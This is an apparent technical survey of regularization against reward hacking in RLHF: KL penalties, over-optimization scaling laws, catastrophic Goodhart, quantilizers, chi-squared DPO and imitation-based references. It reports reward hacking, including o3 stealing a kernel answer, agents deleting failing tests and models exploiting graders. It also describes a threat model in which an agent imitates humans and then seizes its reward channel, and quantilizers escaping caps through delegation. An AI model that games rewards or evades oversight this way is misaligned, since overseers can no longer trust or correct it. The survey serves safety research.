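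Over-optimization is the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it as a function of KL from the starting model. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human raters. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model of the GPT-3 generation against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

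They optimized in two ways. One was PPO, mostly with no KL penalty. The other was best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n moves the policy by ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, so n = 1,000 costs 5.9 nats. Writing d for the square root of KL, they fitted these curves to the gold score:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

The constant a describes the early gains and b the later losses. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so optimization could go further before results got worse. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

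One question in the experiment was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Of 100 answers, the proxy scored a sentence about tornadoes highest, at nearly four times its score for "A sponge", but the gold model scored that sentence at −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and the proxy's highest-scoring answer out of 30,000 had a good gold score again. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

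Surprisingly, gold scores in this experiment depended on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the KL penalty, so a larger β had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a developer can infer little about a safe KL budget for one method from a safe budget for the other. In a discussion of the forum post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, one of the researchers said they had used KL mostly because earlier work did.

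The experiment is old and used another model as its gold standard, but the same curve shape has appeared in other work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging quality. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit.

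Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the safe budget depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution. With a budget of K nats and M comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence can't raise the limit, and it gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors. Even with p = 1, the most generous case, 600 comparisons support a budget of 7.1 nats and 300,000 support 13.3. Five hundred times as much data doesn't even double the useful distance.

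Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. Peak gold reward followed √ln M closely, although ln M fitted about as well for the smallest proxies. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool rather than training a policy, so the rule still needs to be tested under reinforcement learning.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

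All of this assumes that extremely high scores are very rare. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh and Nitsure) shows that the square-root limit on reward gain holds if the reference policy's rewards have sub-Gaussian tails, meaning extreme values are at least about as rare as in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when extreme values are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Insurance losses and stock returns are the usual examples.

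Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. Such a policy raises the total probability of responses scoring above a high threshold t to c/t and slightly scales down the probability of all others. The high-scoring responses score at least t each, so together they add about c or more to the average. As t rises, the policy produces them less often, and the KL divergence goes to zero.

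Suppose the reference model's outputs earn a reward above t with probability t⁻². The table shows the KL divergence that results from raising the average reward by at least 10, at two thresholds, and then by at least 1,000.

| Threshold t | Reference probability of exceeding t | New probability | Added to average reward | KL(new‖reference), nats | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | 10 or more | 0.0105 | 10⁵ |
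| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 10 or more | 0.00015 | 10⁷ |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 or more | 0.00024 | 10¹¹ |

In the first row, the high-scoring responses contribute 0.001 × ln 100,000, or 0.0115 nats, and the slightly rarer ordinary responses subtract 0.0010. The third policy gains a hundred times as much reward as the first, with about a fortieth of the KL divergence. A ratio cap would block all three policies. Some methods penalize the chi-squared divergence instead of KL, and it is about 100 in the first two rows and a million in the third.

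If the high scores are errors, the new policy is no better than the reference. Kwa and colleagues show that when true quality is light-tailed, a policy whose KL approaches zero can't have average quality above the reference's, even if its proxy reward goes to infinity. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. The policy isn't necessarily worse than the reference on average, but the proof doesn't limit the damage from the few responses it now favors. If harm is also heavy-tailed, one response in 100,000 can be enough to cause serious damage.

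Kwa and colleagues proved that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. A bounded reward also rules out the catastrophic case. For instance, if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, no response can score high enough to make up for being extremely rare.

They also tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The models' scores for random token strings looked light-tailed or were ambiguous, and Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. A search for strings that Starling scores too highly found none that a policy could usefully exploit. Using the best string in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about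 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out a heavy tail further out.

The assumption that errors are independent of quality is less plausible than the assumption that they are light-tailed. If both held, the declines Gao and colleagues measured shouldn't have happened, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are related in practice. They give an example in which only responses of ordinary quality receive large errors, so selecting for the highest scores picks out those responses even if the errors are light-tailed. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked.

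The theorem shows that bad policies exist within the KL limit, but not that training would find them. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens responses it has sampled, and a response with probability 10⁻¹² won't be sampled unless the policy first moves toward it. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL. They are more worried about setups that hold KL at a fixed target. Once the average reward is large, a policy trained this way gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

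### Natural sentences and unusual plans

People on AI alignment forums often argue that the KL penalty works at the level of sentences. On this view, it prevents gibberish but hardly restrains long-term plans, so a model can write long, natural paragraphs that conclude it should cheat.

If the reference model gives each token of a meaningless string a probability of 10⁻⁵, always producing a hundred such tokens adds 1,151 nats of KL divergence. Always adopting a plan that the reference would adopt once in 1,000 attempts adds 6.9 nats, however long or damaging the plan is, provided the model carries it out as the reference would have. At β = 0.05, the gibberish needs about 58 points of extra reward to offset the penalty, while the plan needs only 0.35.

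*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) finds a similar imbalance in a model of self-correction that treats writing an answer and deciding whether to try again as separate actions. The immediate penalty on written text grows with the text's length, but the penalty on a decision doesn't. In a worked example, the penalty terms are 0.47 and −0.33 nats for two passages of text, and −0.04 and −0.02 nats for the two decisions.

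Still, the KL penalty does penalize plans somewhat, and the penalty is larger for plans that are less likely under the reference. A scheme that the reference would begin once in 10²⁰ attempts incurs a penalty of 46 nats. The choice of reference therefore matters. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, note that the KL penalty in RLHF relies on a reference that already performs well, and they study cases where no such policy exists. A reference trained on many accounts of cheating, or one that merely imitates a trusted policy, may assign substantial probability to a harmful plan.

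### What developers do with the penalty now

Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10* that the first researchers to use RLHF on language models chose a target for KL and let a controller adjust β. The controller raised β by up to 2% per step when KL was too high and lowered it when KL was too low. Practitioners later moved to a small constant β. The KL penalty was still the most common safeguard of its kind in RLHF in 2026, but developers who train models on tasks with checkable answers have often weakened or removed it.

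Developers who weaken or remove the KL penalty do so mainly because it slows learning. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large open model from China, says that its developers removed the KL term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". The DeepSeek-V3.2 team found that the best strength varied by subject, and that mathematics could benefit from a weak penalty or none. *DeepTool* sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0, although its report still prints the formula. *Euston* (2026), which trained a model to judge whether mathematical claims are true, kept β at 0.001. At the optimum, a response with a reward advantage of 0.014 would then be more likely than an alternative, even if it were a million times less likely under the reference model. The *Euston* report acknowledges that this leaves the model substantial freedom, and therefore treats a separate test of its general abilities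 as essential.

*CARE-RFT* (2026) traces the slowdown to the logarithm in the penalty. When the reference gives a token almost no probability, the penalty on it can grow without limit and overwhelm the reward, and new ways of reasoning may begin with such tokens. In its experiments, training without the penalty improved mathematics scores more, but training with it better preserved the model's factual accuracy and its calibration, meaning how well its confidence matched its chance of being right. Mathematics scores alone would not show these benefits.

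Agents that use tools have given developers another reason to drop the KL penalty. Lambert helped build TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe uses none. Instability grew when the agent took more than 10 turns and was absent below 5. Lambert attributes this instability to differences between the model being trained and the copy that generates the data. Drift from this copy, Lambert says, now limits training more than drift from the starting model does. This has renewed interest in trust regions. Lambert says the Kimi models from K2 to K3 also have no KL penalty and no reference policy.

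Lambert describes research showing that even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to find solutions close to the original model in KL. A later training stage can also bring a model back toward earlier versions of itself. The GLM-5 team ended its training with a step in which earlier checkpoints served as teachers. The model generated text and received a signal based on how much more likely each token was under each teacher than under the model itself, which helped it recover skills it had partly lost.

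Lambert also argues that checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. That is plausible for a mathematics answer, but o3 stole its kernel answer in a task with an automatic check. The reasons developers give for removing the KL penalty concern speed, stability and scores, and none is evidence that a model trained without it is less likely to pick up a rare harmful behavior.

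Some developers keep the penalty but periodically reset its reference to the current model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that i rounds of this have the same optimum as one round with β/i. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the probability of the harmful action would rise from 1 in 7,000 after the first round to 2% after the second and near certainty after the fifth.

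In their experiments, however, resets worked better than a fixed reference with any β they tried. On a summarization task, a 1-billion-parameter model beat human-written summaries 78% of the time with resets and 62% with a fixed reference. The two methods did equally well for one of the other three models tested, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to the long training between resets, which moved the models into regions where the reward model was more accurate.

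### Gradient regularization as a rival

That explanation led to a method, gradient regularization, that can replace the KL penalty entirely. The policy gradient points in the direction in which changing the network's parameters raises the reward fastest, and its length is the steepness of the rise. Gradient regularization subtracts a multiple of the squared length from the objective, so training favors broad plateaus of reward over narrow peaks. The reasoning is that true quality should change little between similar responses, so a sharp jump in the proxy reward between them is probably an error.

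To apply the penalty, the software computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference between the two gradients. In one setup, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

The table shows three of their tests on Qwen 2.5 models. The first measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to reference answers. The other two measure accuracy on GSM8K math problems after training with either a fixed rule or a small language model as the grader.

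| Training | Chat win rate, 3B model | Math, rule as grader, 0.5B model | Math, model as grader, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 44.2% | 52.1% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 44.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 56.2% | 67.8% |

The last two columns help explain why developers disagree about the KL penalty. The penalty lowered the small model's accuracy by 8 points when the grader was a rule, but prevented a collapse when the grader was a language model. In a similar run, an unregularized model learned to exploit its grader by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. Gradient regularization did best in all three tests, although reference resets beat it slightly in one chat experiment where the reward model was especially accurate.

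These models are small, and in the chat test the same model supplied the training preferences and judged the results. The theory also assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favor a region where the reward is flat but wrong. An agent that learns to delete failing tests might be in such a region, since deleting them works however the agent words the command. Gradient regularization also doesn't measure distance from any reference, so it doesn't limit how far the model's behavior can move from what people trusted.

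## Ratio caps, quantilizers and chi-squared penalties

KL divergence penalizes the logarithm of the probability ratio between the new model and the trusted one. Each use of an action that has become a million times likelier therefore adds only twice the penalty of one that has become a thousand times likelier. Designers who worry about rare harms can choose a measure that rises faster with the ratio. A ratio cap forbids any ratio above a fixed number, while a chi-squared penalty penalizes the ratio itself.

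### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the best-known ratio cap in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Taylor's quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference policy's actions, ranked by proxy reward. The reference could be, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests, a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. Write D(a) for the reference's probability of action a. The procedure is:

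1. Sort the actions by proxy reward, highest first.
2. Go down the list adding up D(a) until the total reaches q. If the last action would overshoot, count only the part of its probability that fits.
3. Divide each counted probability by q, so that they sum to 1, and give every other action zero.
4. Draw an action from the result.

Every action ends up with probability at most D(a)/q, so none becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm an action does. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of c(a) times the action's new probability, which is at most Σ c(a)D(a)/q, or 1/q times the reference's expected harm. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times the reference's, and this bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

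No looser rule gives this guarantee. If a policy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted model does, and only that action were harmful, expected harm would exceed the bound. The quantilizer also earns the highest proxy reward of any policy that obeys the cap, because it gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as the cap permits.

In the running example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise the probability of the harmful action from 10⁻⁶ to at most 10⁻⁴. If the action does a million points of damage, the expected damage rises from 1 point to at most 100. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The chosen apple is probably safe even if nobody has inspected it.

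### Best-of-n as a ratio cap

Best-of-n sampling can also make a response at most n times as likely as it is under D. It can return a response a only if at least one of the n draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most nD(a).

The earlier formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares it with the exact divergence, which can level off while the formula keeps rising. For example, if the reference has two equally likely responses, the KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

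When no responses tie, best-of-100 stays somewhat closer to the reference than a quantilizer with the same cap. It gives the top 1% of responses 63% of the probability, while the quantilizer gives them all of it. Its KL is 3.6 nats, compared with 4.6 for the quantilizer, and its chi-squared is 49, compared with 99. It does only slightly worse on the proxy, beating a random reference response 99.0% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the quantilizer.

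In best-of-n, drawing more samples also loosens the cap. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a threshold past which harder selection distorts a model's output without raising its true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, set the cap independently of the number of samples. They penalize a policy only for the probability it gives a response above M times that response's reference probability. The best policy under this penalty is a random draw from the top 1/M of responses, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. With M = 100, a developer could draw 10,000 responses and return one of the best 100 at random. Drawing more would locate the top 1% more accurately without loosening the cap.

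Sriraman and Block prove that the loss from reward hacking then grows with M times the rate at which the reward model misorders pairs of reference responses, however many samples the developer draws. They measure loss by win rate, which is how often the chosen response beats one from the reference. Win rate counts a disastrous response the same as a slightly worse one, so average reward is the more relevant measure for rare disasters. Sriraman and Block's result that well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal depends on using win rate. Earlier work that measured average reward found best-of-n suboptimal.

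### One budget under four measures

The quantilizer with q = 0.01 allows a direct comparison of the measures. It moves 99% of the probability from actions outside the top 1% to actions within it, so its TV is 0.99. Every action it keeps has a ratio of 100, so its KL is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and its chi-squared is 99. Suppose a method accepts any policy that stays within one of these values, and the policy raises the probability of the harmful action as far as that limit allows.

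| Limit | Harmful action rises from 0.000001 to | Expected damage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio of 100 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Chi-squared of 99 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| KL(new‖reference) of 4.6 nats | 0.38 | 380,000 |
| TV of 0.99 | 0.99 | 990,000 |

In the chi-squared row, raising a rare action from probability D to p gives a penalty of about p²/D. With D = 10⁻⁶ and p = 0.01, that is 0.01²/10⁻⁶ = 100. The KL penalty is p ln(p/D) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which at p = 0.38 is 4.9 − 0.3 = 4.6.

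To hold the probability of the harmful action to 10⁻⁴, as the ratio cap does, a developer would have to tighten the KL limit to 0.00036 nats. Two phrasings that the reference model uses equally often could then shift no further than 51.3% and 48.7%, so the model being trained could hardly learn anything. A chi-squared limit that gave the same protection would allow a shift to 55% and 45%, and the ratio cap of 100 allows any split.

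Chi-squared also limits expected harm, but less directly. The increase is at most the square root of the product of chi-squared and the variance of harm under the reference. If every reference action does exactly 1 point of damage, the variance is zero and expected harm can't rise. If one action in a million does a million points and the rest do none, the average is the same, but a chi-squared of 100 allows an increase of up to about 10,000 points.

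### Tests of quantilizers

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating.

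For each task, Carey built a quantilizer by taking human demonstrations, keeping the fraction q with the highest proxy scores, and training a network to imitate them. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy. The agent gamed all three proxies. Its car stayed on the right-hand hill, its robot leaned over and fell, and its pinball player trapped the ball. Quantilizers got a higher true reward than the agent every time, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

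The theory didn't predict this pattern. Of the three tasks, only pinball met the conditions for a guarantee, which require a limit on how much good an action can do beyond what the proxy measures. Suppose half of the reference's actions each do 100 points of unmeasured good and the other half each do 100 points of unmeasured harm, for an average of zero. If the proxy scores the harmful actions slightly higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only from those and averages −100. Average harm has only doubled, from 50 to 100, as the cap allows, but the quantilizer no longer picks the good actions that offset it. Carey proved that if unmeasured good and harm are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

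A simpler experiment shows why choosing at random helps. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) placed an agent on a grid with up to four goal tiles worth 0.9 each and one corrupt tile that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. A standard learning agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. A quantilizing agent received a similar displayed reward and a much higher true reward, though its results varied more. The best setting for the quantilizing agent depended on the number of goal tiles, which a designer may not know in advance.

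### Chi-squared preference optimization

A cap of 100 allows a ratio of 99 without penalty and rules out a ratio of 101, while a chi-squared penalty rises gradually. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) adds a chi-squared penalty to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons of responses without a separate reward model. DPO sets each response's reward to β times the logarithm of its probability ratio, and adjusts the model until these rewards predict which responses people preferred. In theory this gives the same optimum as RLHF with a KL penalty. The paper's method, χPO, replaces the logarithm with the ratio plus its logarithm, which corresponds to a penalty of β times the sum of KL and half of chi-squared.

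Under a KL penalty, the optimal ratio grows exponentially with reward. Under the mixed penalty, it grows roughly linearly once it exceeds 1, which *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes as a more "pessimistic" strategy. If rewards differ by at most B, the largest ratio falls from exp(B/β) to about 1 + B/β. For B = 1 and β = 0.05, an exact calculation gives 18 instead of 485 million. In the earlier example, where a flawed reward model scored the harmful action half a point too high, the probability of that action at β = 0.05 falls from 2% under the KL penalty to 0.0009% under the mixed penalty.

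Huang and colleagues use coverage to justify the chi-squared penalty. Coverage is the average of a policy's probability ratios over its own responses, and it equals 1 + χ². They prove that a reward model's average error on the new policy's responses is at most about its typical error on the reference's responses times the square root of coverage. Keeping χ² small therefore limits how much less accurate the reward model can be on the new policy's responses than on the responses it was trained on.

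Their main theorem bounds how far the trained policy's average true reward can fall below that of any other policy. With a suitable β, the gap is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is the other policy's coverage and n is the number of comparisons. Matching a policy with a coverage of 100, such as the quantilizer with q = 0.01, could therefore take about 100 times as much data as matching one with a coverage of 1. DPO lacks this guarantee because its performance can depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

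An example from the paper shows the difference. Half of the reference's responses are safe responses worth 0.5. Two other responses, each with probability 1 in 2,000, are worth 1 and 0, and the rest are worth 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the reward model may then swap their values. If it does, at β = 0.05 the KL optimum would give the worthless rare response a probability of 96%. The mixed penalty would give it 0.5% and the safe responses 99%.

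The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that people's preferences follow a standard formula based on differences in reward and that the model can represent the optimal policy. The constant in front of the square root grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a comparable guarantee if preferences can be circular, so that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

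They tested χPO by training a 1-billion-parameter model to write summaries, with GPT-4o judging how often its summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods perform about equally well at the standard setting in the first row. χPO better tolerates overtraining and a badly chosen β, although it also got worse after four passes at β = 0.05. The model is small, and the test measured average summary quality, so it gives no evidence about rare harms.

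### Other f-divergences

Wu and colleagues analyze the whole family of f-divergences. They show that, for a large class of them, the optimal ratio for a response with reward r is the value of t at which f′(t) = (r − λ)/β, where f′ is the slope of f and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The slope therefore determines how large the optimal ratio is for a given reward.

For KL(reference‖new), the slope is −1/t, which rises toward zero but never exceeds it, so a limited reward can outweigh the penalty for a very large ratio. In the example with β = 0.05 and a half-point error, the harmful action's probability reaches 90%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, does even worse because it has a maximum value. A large enough reward advantage outweighs the entire penalty and makes the harmful action practically certain. A TV penalty has the same flaw because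 it can never exceed β.

The formula doesn't cover TV or pure chi-squared. Under pure chi-squared, the optimum can cut a response's probability to exactly zero, where the equation no longer holds. Huang and colleagues included a KL term to avoid this.

Wu and colleagues also study learning from comparisons that people make during training. They prove that, for every divergence in the class, the total shortfall over T rounds grows only with ln T, and the choice of f affects only a constant. By their definition, this constant is 1 for KL and at most 1 for KL plus chi-squared, so the theory gives no reason to expect the stricter penalty to slow learning. They assume that the true reward is among a finite set of candidates. They also measure shortfall from each objective's own optimum, so the result can't show which optimum is safer.

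### Long runs

Caps on individual steps multiply, just as limits on individual tokens do. Suppose a harmful plan has three steps, and the reference takes each with probability 0.01, so it completes the plan once in a million attempts. Capping the probability ratio at 100 for the whole plan limits a new model to completing it once in 10,000 attempts, whereas capping the ratio at 100 for each step allows the model to complete it every time, because the three caps multiply to a million.

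In an example from AI alignment forums, a trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and the reference chooses between the two at random. A cap of 2 permits any sequence of trades. If another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and later runs the file as a program, the agent can write any program without exceeding the cap.

Applying the cap to the agent's whole course of action restores the guarantee, but the agent then gets only one selection from the top 1% to cover perhaps a year of decisions. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. Caps on single steps are enough when each decision does separate harm and doesn't affect later situations, because total harm is then at most 1/q times the reference's total. The trading agent doesn't meet that condition. Some methods instead apply the chi-squared penalty to the situations an agent reaches.

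### Harm in the reference

A cap also doesn't protect against harm that is already common in the reference. If the reference misleads users in 1% of its answers, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can mislead them in every answer. One remedy is to choose q so that 1/q times the reference's expected harm is still acceptable, which requires estimating that harm. *Embedded Agency* asks how anyone would do this and where the trusted distribution comes from. Testers would need about three million runs without seeing a particular harm to be 95% confident that it happens less than once in a million runs.

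Choosing q is also risky because lowering it raises measured reward even when it makes harm more likely. A developer who tunes q by measured reward therefore gets no warning. If the harmful action in the running example has the highest proxy score, its probability is 10⁻⁴ at q = 0.01, 1% at q = 10⁻⁴ and 100% at q = 10⁻⁶.

### How much optimization remains

One critic on the forums argues that a quantilizer is little different from an ordinary optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. For q = 0.01 that is 6.6 bits, or 4.6 nats of KL. In a long list of strategies drawn at random from the reference, one in the top fraction q should appear within roughly the first 1/q entries, and identifying it takes about log₂(1/q) bits. The critic considers quantilizers a failure because people at MIRI had already looked at controlling an AI by restricting its input and output, and were generally not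 satisfied with it.

The equivalence is in the two systems' proxy scores, and equal proxy scores don't imply equal harm. The argument also needs a reference under which short instructions such as "run this program" are fairly common. An optimizer that can name any short program may find a dangerous one, while 6.6 bits of selection among things that careful people do can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million act to at most one in 10,000. At q = 10⁻⁶ the critic is right about the running example, since 20 bits are enough to select the harmful action every time.

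A quantilizer could also escape its limit by handing the task to a system that has none. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if this would be bizarre under the reference. The cap applies to delegation as it does to any other action, but the reply is weak for a reference based on AI engineers, because their job is to build stronger optimizers.

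In its 2025 paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence, Google DeepMind expects limited optimization to reduce performance too much. This is a serious objection for hard problems. If a model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts, a cap of 100 can raise that to 50%. If it solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the cap leaves it at one in 10 million. The cap depends only on how rare an action is, so it applies even to a brilliant proof. Using the improved model as the new reference and repeating the process would help, but two rounds with a cap of 100 allow a ratio of 10,000 relative to the original model.

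Quantilizers can also require a lot of computation. Sriraman and Block prove that in the worst case, matching the best policy under a cap of M takes roughly M samples, so q = 10⁻⁶ could require about a million responses for each answer. A model that had learned to behave like a quantilizer wouldn't need all these samples, but how to train one is an open problem, according to a commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization.

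MIRI suggests limiting the quantilizer's impact only within a chosen domain. A company might apply the cap only to an agent's decisions to delete files or send payments, and leave its mathematical reasoning unconstrained. This would recover much of the lost performance, but people would have to know in advance which decisions could do serious harm, which the original guarantee didn't require.

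## When the reference only imitates the trusted policy

To apply any of the limits described so far, a developer needs to know how likely the trusted policy is to take each action. If the trusted policy is a group of people behaving acceptably, nobody knows those probabilities. Developers can instead train a model to predict what the people would do and measure distance from that model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL limit can lose much of its protection when it is measured from this kind of model instead of from the people themselves.

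### Two short distances that don't add up

Training a model to predict people makes KL(people‖imitator) small. This divergence averages over what people do, so it barely penalizes the imitator for giving some probability to things people would never do. The constraint on the new policy limits KL(new‖imitator). Since KL doesn't obey the triangle inequality, both of these divergences can be tiny while KL(new‖people) is infinite.

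Suppose the people never wipe a shared drive, but the imitator gives that action a probability of 0.001 because its data can't rule it out. KL(people‖imitator) is only 0.001 nats. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL from the imitator but infinite KL from the people.

Optimization makes the gap matter more. In the running example with a half-point reward error and β = 0.05, the optimum takes the harmful action 2% of the time if the reference is the people's policy. If the reference is an imitator that gives the action a probability of 10⁻³, the optimum takes it 96% of the time, even though the imitator is only 0.001 nats from the people's policy.

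Someone who simply ran this imitator would see the harmful action about once in 1,000 decisions. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject several arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. Their position is compatible with the 2024 result, which concerns an agent that searches for whatever the imitator does not rule out.

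### Why an imitator can't rule out a reward maximizer

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that treats every computer program as a hypothesis. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more at first. As data arrive, weight shifts to the programs that predicted the data well. The imitator's forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' forecasts.

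The theorem applies when something unprecedented happens, meaning an event E that has never occurred in the agent's history. From then on, some policy earns close to the highest achievable proxy reward while its total KL from the imitator is at most

Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(c) + d bits

K is the length of the shortest program for something. K(E) is for recognizing the event, K(U) for computing the proxy reward, and K(c) for a cutoff that determines when a plan is good enough. The constant d covers the code that searches for the plan. The proof runs as follows:

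1. Take any program that predicts the people's actions.
2. Write a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens, and afterwards predicts that the people will follow a plan with nearly the highest proxy reward.
3. The twin is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2⁻ᐞ times the original's, with Δ as the exponent.
4. Before E happens, the two programs have made identical predictions, so no amount of data can have changed their relative weight.
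5. Every program has such a twin, so together the twins hold at least that same fraction of all the weight. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives this fraction of its probability to the reward-maximizing plan.

The bound doesn't depend on how the people behaved. Even if they had acted safely in every recorded decision, the twins would still have the same share of the weight. The proof also limits the probability ratio, so a ratio cap or chi-squared limit measured from the imitator has the same weakness. Exploiting it takes a much larger allowance, though. If Δ is 20 bits, the plan needs a KL limit of only 14 nats but a ratio cap of about a million.

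Cohen and colleagues worry about an agent that could get near-maximal reward only by taking control of its own reward signal and preventing people from intervening. Such an agent could imitate people, which would use none of its KL budget, until something unprecedented happened, and then use the budget to switch plans.

How realistic this is depends on Δ. The paper calls d small, since it covers a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But a budget of 20 nats is 29 bits, or less than four characters of ordinary code. An agent allowed 0.01 nats per token over 100,000 tokens has 1,000 nats, or about 180 characters, which might be enough for d in a compact language. The theorem is therefore more worrying for long-running agents than for a single chatbot reply.

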